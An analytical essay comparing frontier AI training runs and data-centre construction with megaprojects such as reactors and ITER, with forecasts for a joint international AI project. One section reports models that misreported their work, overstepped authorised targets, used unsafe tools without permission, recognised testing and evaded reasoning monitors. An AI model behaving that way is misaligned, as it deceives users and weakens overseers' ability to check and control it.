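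In the worst case, numbers overflow during training and leave the model useless. Argonne completed two runs of a model with 2 billion weights, but its run with 80 billion collapsed within 14 steps. The loss looked normal until the end, and the only warning came one step earlier, when the size of the proposed adjustment to the weights became infinite. Three training methods failed in the same way. Foreman therefore blames the use of a low-precision number format for so wide a model, and recommends starting with smaller adjustments and capping their size. One of the attempts used about 6,100 machine-hours.

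Spare machines don't help with a failure like this, because every machine has the same problem. This is another example of a flaw in the module, but here it did not show up in the smaller versions.

### GPT-4.5

In April 2025, OpenAI staff spoke publicly and with unusual frankness about training GPT-4.5, a difficult frontier run they had begun preparing for about two years earlier. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, explains that the systems used to train GPT-4 couldn't have trained GPT-4.5. The new model needed several clusters of machines working together, and new kinds of fault appeared at that scale.

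One bug involved torch.sum, a routine function that adds numbers. It occurred rarely and produced wrong results without stopping the run, so engineers spent a long time tracking it down.

By the end, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people and less trouble. This is the clearest evidence that experience carries over between frontier runs, but its use was limited because OpenAI had no reason to make GPT-4 again. Another step of the same size needed new research. The staff thought data would be the main constraint on the next model, and estimated that language models learn about 100,000 times less than people do from the same amount of data. They expected to make progress through many small gains in data efficiency.

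Whether GPT-4.5 was a failure depends on what OpenAI forecast. Its test scores were weak but its loss was not, so if OpenAI forecast only the loss, the run may have gone as planned.

### Late and disappointing models

The press had been describing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally, as a disappointment for months. Models from Google and Anthropic received similar coverage in late 2024, as did Meta's in 2025. For three of these models, the press reports can be compared with the companies' own statements.

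| Model | What the company stated | What the press reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | OpenAI described new faults at scale, after release | The Information: a much smaller gain than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Anthropic promised it for later in 2024, then removed the date from its website | Bloomberg: the timetable had slipped | Never released |
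| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta previewed it in April 2025 while still training it | The Wall Street Journal: delayed because engineers were struggling to improve it enough | Not released by the end of 2025 |

Claude 3.5 Opus shows how hard it is to tell a weak model from an unprofitable one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote that the model had performed well and that Anthropic kept it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* replies that the model could have performed well and still been a disappointment. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model that was only slightly better. But OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription suggested that customers would have paid for a dramatically better model, so Claude 3.5 Opus probably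 wasn't dramatically better.

That is a sensible inference about the product, but it is weak evidence about the run, which may have reached its forecast loss on time and on budget. The unreleased model also had some value if it improved Sonnet, whereas the owners of the half-built reactors at V. C. Summer had nothing they could use.

OpenAI's pretraining losses fell again in 2026, which showed that larger pretraining runs could still bring gains, contrary to what some readers had concluded from these reports. A disappointing run can evidently reflect the training recipe used at the time rather than a general limit on scaling.

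### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a different kind of failure in September 2026. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the model's planned October release, the Wall Street Journal reported (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

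GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to solve part of this problem. OpenAI had tested whether models given a very hard or impossible task go beyond the target they are authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. GPT-6.1 may have failed different tests, but good behaviour in one version did not guarantee it in the next.

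| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI dates its GPT-6 Astra system card |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 26 October | OpenAI publishes safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI therefore had a replacement out 50 days after the cancellation. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks past the planned October date for a better Astra. Few megaprojects could replace a whole lost unit that quickly.

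The fifty days probably don't show how long it takes to repair a model, though, because pretraining alone takes weeks or months and testing comes after it. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, it was already talking about future models it expected to be more capable, so GPT-6.2 was most likely well under way. The interval shows the advantage of having several models in progress at once. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also suggests that the failure of one 6.1 model didn't stop work on another, Terra.

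As with the French N4 reactors, overlap means that lessons may arrive too late and a flaw in shared parts can appear in both models. GPT-6.2 shows some signs of this. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That looks like a milder form of the dishonesty Jain described in GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more awareness that it was being tested, which makes good scores less reassuring, and in some tests it was better at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning.

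These comparisons are with GPT-6, so they don't measure how much better GPT-6.2 is than the model OpenAI rejected. We can conclude that a series of runs lets a company recover its release schedule quickly, but it is much less clear whether the company can recover as quickly from a safety problem. It may also have to accept a slower schedule. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

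### Why nobody can calculate an overrun rate

The overruns in these cases can't be compared with those of dams and solar farms, because developers don't publish the cost, date and capability they expected when they approved a run.

Outsiders are also least likely to hear about failed runs. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after the Journal had reported it. Anthropic's promise of Claude 3.5 Opus disappeared from a web page. A run that a company abandons before announcing a name may leave no public trace.

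Suppose a company approves ten runs at $100 million each. Seven cost $110 million each and lead to released models, and the company abandons the other three after spending $150 million on each. An outsider who could see only the costs of the released models would calculate an overrun of 10%, but the overrun across all ten runs is 22%, and the company has spent $174 million for every model it released. Flyvbjerg's database also leaves out abandoned projects, so a fair comparison would have to treat them the same way for both training runs and megaprojects.

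A more basic difficulty is that a training run can always meet its budget, because the developer decides how many chip-hours to pay for and stops when they run out. Mistakes raise the cost of an Olympics because its date is fixed, but a developer with a fixed amount of compute can't easily spend more, so its mistakes result in a weaker model. A table of cost overruns could therefore make training look as low-risk as solar projects even if half the models fell short of expectations.

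One way around this is to estimate how much compute the developer would have needed to reach the forecast loss. In the last section's invented example, it would have needed 2.6 times as much as planned. The run would have finished on budget, but its overrun on this measure is larger than the average for nuclear plants. The measure is harsh because small differences in loss turn into large differences in compute, and it also ignores post-training. It would still be more informative than cost alone.

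### A record that would allow a comparison

The record would start when a company approves the large run, which is the nearest equivalent to a final investment decision.

| At approval | At the end |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours and dollars, including an allowance for restarts | Chip-hours and dollars used, and the share lost to restarts |
| Expected dates for the end of training and for release | Actual dates, with the length of any safety pause |
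| Forecast loss and test scores, with ranges | Measured loss and test scores |
| Safety tests and the results required | Results, and any requirement that changed |
| Whether the base model is new or reused | Whether the company released the model, kept it for internal use or abandoned it |

Companies should register every training run above a certain size when they approve it, as medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. Otherwise, failed runs will be missing from the record. Companies should also record the cost of preparation, because the final run uses a minority of research compute. A record of GPT-4.5 that began with the approval of its final run could leave out most of the two years before it.

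Even a complete record would have to cover about 70 runs to show whether training goes more than 50% over budget as rarely as modular natives (8.3%) or as often as other projects (18.7%), with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If five companies each approved four large runs a year, that would take three and a half years, and their methods would change a great deal in that time. A confidential record held by an auditor or regulator might be easier to get than a public one, because competitors could learn a lot from a forecast of cost and capability.

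### Are IT projects a fair substitute?

Without such a record, one could borrow the figure for IT, a mean overrun of 1.73, because training resembles IT projects in some ways. Training is mostly software, small bugs can hold up very expensive work, and some faults appear only when all the parts run together. People who have worked on large IT systems would recognize GPT-4.5's trouble with a function that adds numbers.

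But 1.73 is probably too pessimistic for the cost of a single training run, because a run is short and mainly uses chip time, which has a known price. A developer can also stop a failing run and keep the last checkpoint, while the owner of a failing IT system often has to keep paying because a tax office or hospital still needs a working one.

The comparison with IT projects works better for preparing a new base model, which can take years and involve a lot of new software. But a minority of disastrous projects account for the whole 73% average overrun in IT, so a company planning a new base model should probably worry less about an overrun of that size than about a small chance of something far worse.

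We also can't learn anything from IT overruns about a model that works but is unsafe to release. Drug development may be a better comparison for GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company can develop a drug on time and on budget and still have to abandon it because of its side effects.

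## Are the data centres that training needs modular projects?

A data-centre campus is a construction project that costs billions of dollars, so the evidence on megaprojects applies to it more directly than to a training run. Flyvbjerg's 2021 paper lists server farms among the things that scale up by repetition. The 2026 paper on modular natives separates "hyperscaling" in computing from its own concept. That distinction seems right, because a company can easily add servers only where it already has a building and enough electricity. Electricity often determines when a campus can open, even though servers make up most of its cost.

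### What the money buys

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a campus with one gigawatt (GW) of power, about as much as a million American homes use, costs about $41 billion. A 200-megawatt (MW) training campus costs $8.2 billion, of which 68% goes on IT equipment. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of its power, which leaves enough for about 1,170 racks, the cabinets that hold the chips.

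Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) also attributes 68% of the cost to IT equipment, but its total is about $30 billion per gigawatt, roughly a quarter below Van Nieuwerburgh's.

| Part of a 200 MW campus | Cost | What repeats | What ties it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, racks and other IT equipment | $5.6 billion | Nearly identical racks | The building's power and cooling |
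| Cooling and electrical units | Part of $2.2 billion for the facility | Chillers, batteries, generators | Climate and type of rack |
| Building shells | Part of the same $2.2 billion | Halls of one design | Ground, rack weight |
| Grid connection | Part of $0.4 billion for power infrastructure | Some equipment | Local lines, substations and power plants |
| On-site power, if any | Varies | Turbines | Fuel supply, air permits |
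| Permits | Varies | Very little | Local and state rules |

Racks are the most modular part of a data centre. An owner can switch on the first few hundred while workers install the rest. But a rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5–10 kilowatts, and a current AI rack can draw well over 100 and often needs liquid cooling. Many existing data centres can't take such racks without an extensive refit. So even if an owner can swap racks freely within one generation of chips, the building may not suit the next generation.

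Cooling equipment is also installed as many separate units. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 campus in Memphis had 121 chillers by September 2025, enough for about 200 MW, and the company later added more.

Companies can also build the same shell repeatedly, or install chips before the permanent shell is ready. In 2025 Meta put chips in climate-controlled tents, with prefabricated power and cooling modules, while its permanent buildings were unfinished. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction, ranks this as the fastest project of the year in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). But Meta's average across 11 projects was slower than the industry's.

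### Build times at three campuses

Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table draws on Epoch's pages for Colossus 2, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. It gives IT power, which excludes cooling and other overheads, and counts months from the start of land clearing.

| Campus | Land clearing began | First computing | Later capacity |
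|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW, September 2025 (16 months) | 824 MW, November 2026, estimated (29 months) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW, June 2025 (16 months) | 1,037 MW, October 2026, estimated (32 months) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 239 MW, October 2025 (8 months) | 946 MW, June 2026 (15 months) |

These are very short times for projects worth more than $30 billion each. The quickest of France's last four reactors took 11 years.

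Abilene also shows the value of finishing in stages. It has eight buildings of 103 MW each, and OpenAI could use the first one more than a year before the last were ready. If every building ran at full capacity from its estimated opening date, by 1 November 2026 the campus would have done as much computing as all eight buildings together could do in almost five months.

Plans for a campus can also change without wasting the existing buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes how OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.1 GW and moved the planned capacity to other sites. Microsoft took on the adjacent 900 MW, and OpenAI kept using the original campus.

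The fastest sites had a head start, though. Abilene's first two buildings could draw on a 200 MW substation that dated from 2022, and Colossus 2 began beside an existing building. Build times also depend on where the count begins. For Abilene's first phase, Epoch AI gives 16 months from land clearing, while Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months from the start of vertical construction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives 13 months.

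We can't tell from these dates whether builders get faster with practice, because some of the dates are estimates based on the assumption that they don't. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and it estimates the dates for some later buildings from the time that earlier ones took.

The public estimates don't show cost overruns either. Epoch's cost figures for all three campuses come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power at every stage, which suggests that Epoch multiplies capacity by a fixed price. If so, its estimate for a campus would be the same whether or not the project went over budget.

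We can at least check schedule forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when several campuses would reach 1 GW of total power. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so 1 GW means roughly 770 MW of IT power.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
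| Meta's Prometheus | May 2026 | Probably not by late November | At least 6 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

All four forecasts were too early, even though Epoch AI made them when construction was well under way. Part of Prometheus's shortfall comes from a correction in Epoch's *Changelog*, which records that Epoch had counted some buildings by mistake.

Abilene may be later than the table suggests. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) gives March 2026 as the original finish date and says that the site may not have full power until mid-2027. Epoch extrapolated its November date for the last two buildings from satellite images. In September, Oracle, which owns the chips, had confirmed only six of the eight buildings. The original plan allowed 22 months from land clearing. The actual time is 29 months if Epoch is right, about a third longer than planned,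 and around 37 months if Palladium's later date is right, about two thirds longer.

Satellite images are particularly weak evidence about the last stage of a project. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 0.6 GW of working capacity, counting two buildings that looked finished from outside. Days later Oracle posted that only 0.2 GW of computing was running, and Epoch AI halved its estimate.

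### Announced, started and finished projects

Three famous campuses are a small and favourable sample, and broader surveys have found many delays. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres, totalling 16 GW, that developers planned to complete that year. It expected 30–50% of them to slip to 2027 or later, according to Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*. In 2025, 26% missed their planned completion year.

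The analytics group SynMax checked construction progress in satellite images and found that about 40% of American AI data centre projects due in 2026 would probably finish more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* relays the finding from the Financial Times, along with denials from OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy.

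Yet SynMax also reported that builders had become five months faster, measured from the first structure to completion across 138 projects due in 2025. It credits standardised modular designs, tighter control of supplies, and temporary structures like Meta's tents. The company has an interest in selling its forecasts, and it left extreme delays out of the medians. The two findings don't conflict, because they describe different things.

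| Projects counted | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for 2026 (Sightline) | Share expected to open in a later year | 30–50% |
| Due in 2026 (SynMax) | Share expected to finish over three months late | About 40% |
| Announced for 2026 (SynMax) | Number likely to open that year | About 200 of nearly 600 |
| Due in 2025 and started (SynMax) | Construction time | Five months shorter |

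Builders may now finish a typical campus faster but still be unable to meet the dates developers promise. Many announced projects also never start, so a study of finished campuses would leave them out, much as a list of released models leaves out abandoned training runs.

Sightline's own figures suggest that its forecast was optimistic. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that up to 11 of the 16 GW, or 69% of the planned capacity, had shown no sign of construction by February. At a typical build time of 12–18 months, even projects started then would open between February and August 2027. The forecast of 30–50% counts projects rather than gigawatts, so it could still be right if the unstarted capacity belonged to a few very large projects.

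These rates are not directly comparable with the overruns in Flyvbjerg's data, which are measured from the final investment decision. A developer can announce a campus before securing financing, land or power, so a project that slips may be one its owner had not yet committed to.

2026 is not quite over, so there is no final count yet, and the signs so far are mixed. Sightline expected a record amount of new capacity despite the delays, and Abilene and Colossus 2 both grew greatly. But Stargate's next campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Press reports had said that all 1.4 GW would be delivered in the second half of 2026.

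Oracle insisted in the spring that all its sites for OpenAI were on time. Part of the disagreement may be over what "delivery" means. Epoch AI explains that the developer, Vantage, promised only the first building for late 2026. By delivery, Vantage meant handing the building to the tenant, not having the chips running. Epoch projects that the full campus will be complete at the end of 2028.

### Why standard units don't remove delay

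The cost of a campus is a sum, while its opening date is closer to a maximum:

opening date ≈ the latest of (building, chips, power, permits)

If a developer needs 16 months for the building and 55 for the grid connection, and works on both at the same time, a design that saves five months on the building doesn't make the campus open any earlier. Modularity therefore improves costs and schedules differently. Errors in estimating the price of a thousand racks can partly cancel out, but delivering racks early can't make up for a late substation. If the grid connection has only an even chance of being ready on time, the campus has at most an even chance of opening on time.

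The figure of 55 months is realistic. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that American requests to connect 200 MW or more take longer than that to process. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure, and that electricity is the binding constraint in many places. A utility has to work out how a campus will affect particular lines, substations and power plants, and approving one large customer changes how much capacity is left for the next. A developer can reuse its building plans in another state, but it needs a new grid study. In Baldwin and Clark's terms, a grid connection is a poor module because it depends heavily on everything else on the same network.

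Solar farms also need grid connections, yet their average cost overrun is only 1%. This may be because overruns are measured from the final investment decision, which can come after an owner has spent years waiting for a connection. A solar farm could therefore have a small overrun and still open long after its developer first proposed it. Data centres might also have small overruns, even if half of the announced ones were late.

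Many developers avoid the grid queue by generating their own power. At least three of Stargate's seven American sites will use on-site gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs. Cleanview reports that Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, ordered its first ten turbines in December 2024, applied for an air permit the next month and finished 360 MW of generating capacity in January 2026. That took 13 months, less than a quarter of the time a large grid request takes.

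Turbines are repeated units, but too many buyers want them at once. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker, is sold out beyond 2030. A standard part can therefore hold up the whole industry, because fast production is little help to a customer at the back of the line. Construction executives have also reported shortages of specialist workers such as electricians and pipe fitters.

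On-site power also faces local obstacles. xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval. Residents can also object to the campus itself. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a site, has banned future data centres.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that local conditions matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the typical time from project approval to running chips at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Developers in different countries can buy the same IT equipment at similar prices, so much of the difference presumably comes from grids and regulation. The estimates are uncertain, and they exclude early planning and land permits, so they may understate how much the site matters.

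SynMax, by contrast, claims that location has largely stopped affecting build speed, because developers use the same templates everywhere. That may be true of American projects that have started construction, but it doesn't account for the time developers spend waiting to start or for projects that never start.

Campuses are also getting bigger, which makes the local part of the work harder to repeat. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the record grows about fivefold in the two years it takes to build a typical American campus. A developer can keep up by adding copies of the same building, but can't count on getting 5 GW of power by repeating a 1 GW connection five times, because the nearby lines and power plants may be able to support only the first.

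### The cost of a late opening

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in the United States over a 12-year life. A three-month delay costs $178 million, and a one-year delay costs $543 million, more than 5% of the data centre's roughly $10 billion value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, less than a one-year delay. A developer should therefore be willing to pay a great deal for gas turbines that let it open a year earlier.

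The data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month at first, so a one-year delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The loss is much smaller because most of that revenue still comes in later. Money already spent on construction also earns nothing during the delay. The model leaves out much that matters to an AI developer, such as whether it falls behind its rivals while it waits for chips.

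Owners currently have some protection against delays because chips, the most expensive part, usually arrive last. If the power is late, an owner may be able to delay the racks too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that owners could lose this protection as companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates, which might leave chips in warehouses without power to run them.

The model uses mostly public data. A 100 MW data centre is now too small for frontier training. If losses grew in proportion to size, a one-year delay would cost a 1 GW campus more than $5 billion. These losses would not count as a cost overrun, so a campus built on budget could still incur them.

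### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place could build several smaller campuses and train one model across them. In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a developer might do this with 10 GW, by building data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States and linking them with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each plant has 300–800 MW to spare.

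The method is data parallelism, in which each site keeps a copy of the model and processes its share of every batch of text. The sites then exchange and combine the adjustments they have calculated for the weights, and update every copy before starting the next batch.

Epoch's example is a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times the threshold in California and New York, on a model with 72 trillion weights. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to get through about 1.8 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch allows a twentieth of that time, about a quarter of a second, for the exchange. With 16 bits for each weight's adjustment,

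exchange time ≈ cable delay + data / bandwidth ≈ 0.024 s + (1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits) / (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) ≈ 0.22 s.

Light crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so distance adds little delay. Moving the data takes most of the time and requires a connection with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Training would take at most five days longer.

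Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two campuses of one design, called Fairwater, that the company has linked to train models together. Microsoft chose separate locations because of the availability of land and power. Fairwater is probably the nearest thing in AI to a repeated campus, though the announcement gives no figures on whether the second was cheaper or faster to build.

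Spreading a training run across sites makes the computing capacity more modular, but not the run itself. A developer can build, finance and use each campus separately, and a delay at one needn't stop work on another. During pretraining, however, a slow site holds up the others, just as a slow chip holds up other chips, and the network between sites adds equipment that can fail.

The benefit therefore depends on whether the developer can start before every site is ready. Suppose the 23 sites are the same size, each has a 70% chance of opening on time, and delays are independent. The chance that all open on time is about one in 3,700, but on average 16 would be ready, and they could complete the 100-day run in about 143 days. A developer with one giant campus would have a 30% chance of having nothing ready on time, unless the campus also opened in stages. However, a shortage of turbines could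 delay many of the 23 sites at once.

Smaller sites don't necessarily avoid the long wait for a grid connection. All 23 sites in Epoch's example are above 200 MW, and connection requests of that size take more than 55 months, so the plan depends on utilities letting developers use spare capacity sooner. One study that Epoch cites found that the American grid has 76 GW of spare capacity for data centres that can cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. The developer would also need permits in many places instead of one.

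For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt, and to spread their largest runs across sites only when they can't find enough power in one place. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data are easier to divide than pretraining, because the sites need to exchange less information. A developer that spends more of its compute on them can make more use of whichever campuses are ready.

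## What does the evidence imply for a joint international AI project?

Several groups want governments to build advanced AI together, because few countries could pay for it alone. A joint project would buy the same chips as a private company and wait in the same queues for electricity. But its members would also have to agree on matters that a company's managers can decide themselves, and most of the proposed projects would start with no experience training a frontier model.

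### What the proposals would build

The best-known plan is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European governments share near Geneva. In September 2024, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues set out a version in *CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They budget €30–35 billion over three years, a third of the EU's seven-year research fund, according to the centre's *Op-ed*. The money would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and house them on at most five campuses.

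The researchers would divide the computing power among three to ten programmes, each testing a different route to trustworthy AI, rather than try to beat American companies using the same methods. A follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), gives each programme five to seven years, which is longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2. It makes large general-purpose models one strand among several, so the plan is a portfolio of research programmes more than a series of frontier models.

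*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by Oxford University, proposes that "bridge powers" pool their data centres, researchers and data. Bridge powers are countries with strong AI skills that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They would also share pretraining, so that companies in each country could do their own post-training and build their own products. The memo proposes a platform, in the sense used earlier, with many small exploratory projects and a few large ones, and notes that each generation of models usually takes several training runs.

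Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs at highly secure sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot, gradually increase investment based on the results, and finally absorb the remaining projects.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5, then the leading model. In response, Leicht (2026), a sceptic of a joint project, estimated in *The Moonshot* that owning a frontier model would cost other democracies about $500 billion over four years. This is the most expensive version of the project.

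| Proposal | What it would build | One effort or a series? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Up to five campuses and 3–10 research programmes | A portfolio, with large models as one strand |
| Blueprint | Pooled data centres and shared base models | A series |
| Belfield | A pilot, then larger secure facilities | A series that absorbs other projects |
| Leicht | A laboratory with about 3 million chips | One all-or-nothing commitment, with successive models |

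None of the four would stake everything on a single giant training run.

### The comparison with ITER

The obvious warning is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research starts in 2034. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's contribution alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*). That total is slightly more than Juijn and colleagues budget for all their chips, networks and buildings.

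Much of the trouble came from building a machine nobody had built before. ITER will hold its plasma in a ring-shaped steel vessel made of nine sectors. In 2022 the project found that the edges of some sectors were too irregular to weld together as planned, and that cooling pipes on the surrounding heat shields had cracked. Workers had to lift out a module they had already installed.

A country working alone can have this kind of trouble too. The United States cancelled its own fusion experiment, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, after costs rose far above estimates that outsiders had checked. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) report in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* that the experiment's planners had badly underestimated how hard the new parts would be to make, correct and inspect.

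Shared control added other difficulties. ITER's members contribute mostly parts, which gives work to their own industries. South Korea made four of the nine vacuum vessel sectors and Europe made five, finishing the last only in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). A single buyer could have ordered all nine from one factory, where workers would have learned from each. Partners are also hard to remove. Russia still has a role in the project despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

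The ill-fitting sectors were a new kind of product and came from two separate suppliers, so it is hard to say how much of ITER's delay each factor caused. The American experiment suggests that novelty alone could explain a lot of it.

ITER has recently gone better, and repetition may be one reason. Crews had installed the sixth of nine nearly identical modules by the end of July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered in the seventh in late November, and the last two should follow by spring or the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). But the vessel can't hold a plasma with only seven of its nine modules, so ITER doesn't get the main benefits of modularity even though it is built from modules.

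### Standard chips under shared control

Supporters of a joint AI project can reply that the comparison fails because AI hardware comes in standard units. They are right about the hardware. A GB200 works the same way in Finland as in Texas, and a project can start training once half its order has arrived. An AI project can also buy existing hardware, whereas ITER's engineers had to invent much of what they needed.

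Even if a joint project uses standard chips, its members still have to decide where to put them. Juijn and colleagues expect governments to be tempted to spread the hardware over every participating country, which would make training much less efficient, and this is why they set the limit of five campuses. Leicht expects politics to increase the number of host countries, because some treasuries will want the investment at home. Each extra site needs its own permits and grid connection, which are the most likely causes of delay for a data centre.

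The Blueprint would also let members contribute computing power, data or staff instead of money, which is closer to ITER's system than a common fund would be. Computers would be easier to combine than steel parts that don't fit, but clusters with different chips and networks still need different software, and the slowest cluster would hold up a shared pretraining run.

A standard part may also have only one source. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that getting enough computing power means, in practice, buying chips from American companies. Leicht thinks buying these chips without American interference would be harder than building the data centres. He suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that the United States needs, which he calls "a highly risky bet". Belfield's partnership would avoid this problem because the United States would lead it.

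So ITER is a poor guide to the cost of AI hardware but a fair warning about sites, contributions and partners.

### Forecasting a €30 billion budget

Reference class forecasting adjusts a project's estimated cost by how far similar finished projects exceeded their budgets, so that the forecast doesn't depend on planners' optimism. Woodruff and colleagues explain that some institutions raise the budget until it has a chosen chance, such as 50% or 80%, of covering the project's cost.

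The method works best when there are many similar projects. Nobody has built a fleet of fusion power stations, so the planners of STEP, a British prototype, had to combine data from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport. Woodruff and colleagues question whether the risks of one sector carry over to another but see no practical alternative yet. Forecasters of a joint AI project also lack data on comparable projects, because companies don't publish the budgets they approved for frontier models.

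The table applies four of the project classes in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data to a €30 billion budget. The last column uses the share of projects in each class that went more than 50% over budget.

| Reference class | Mean overrun | Forecast cost | Chance of exceeding €45 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.01 | €30 billion | 2% |
| Buildings | 1.58 | €47 billion | 28% |
| IT | 1.73 | €52 billion | 18% |
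| Nuclear power | 2.20 | €66 billion | 55% |

A few disasters raise the mean forecast for IT to €52 billion, but €45 billion would be enough in more than 80% of cases. A treasury that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore set aside less than the mean, but it should also decide in advance what to do if the project is one of the disasters.

No single class fits the whole project, so it makes sense to forecast the parts separately. Suppose equipment takes two thirds of the budget (€20 billion) and buildings and power take the remaining €10 billion. The mean forecast for the whole project is the sum of the mean forecasts for the parts.

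| Class for equipment | Class for buildings and power | Total forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Solar (€20.2 billion) | Fossil thermal power (€11.8 billion) | €32.0 billion |
| Solar (€20.2 billion) | Buildings (€15.8 billion) | €36.0 billion |
| IT (€34.6 billion) | Buildings (€15.8 billion) | €50.4 billion |

Changing the class for the equipment moves the total by more than €14 billion, compared with €4 billion for the buildings. The total therefore depends mainly on the equipment's class, and the right class depends on what "equipment" includes. Solar is reasonable if a supplier delivers and installs complete racks at a fixed price, but IT is better if the project also has to write its own software for connecting clusters in several countries.

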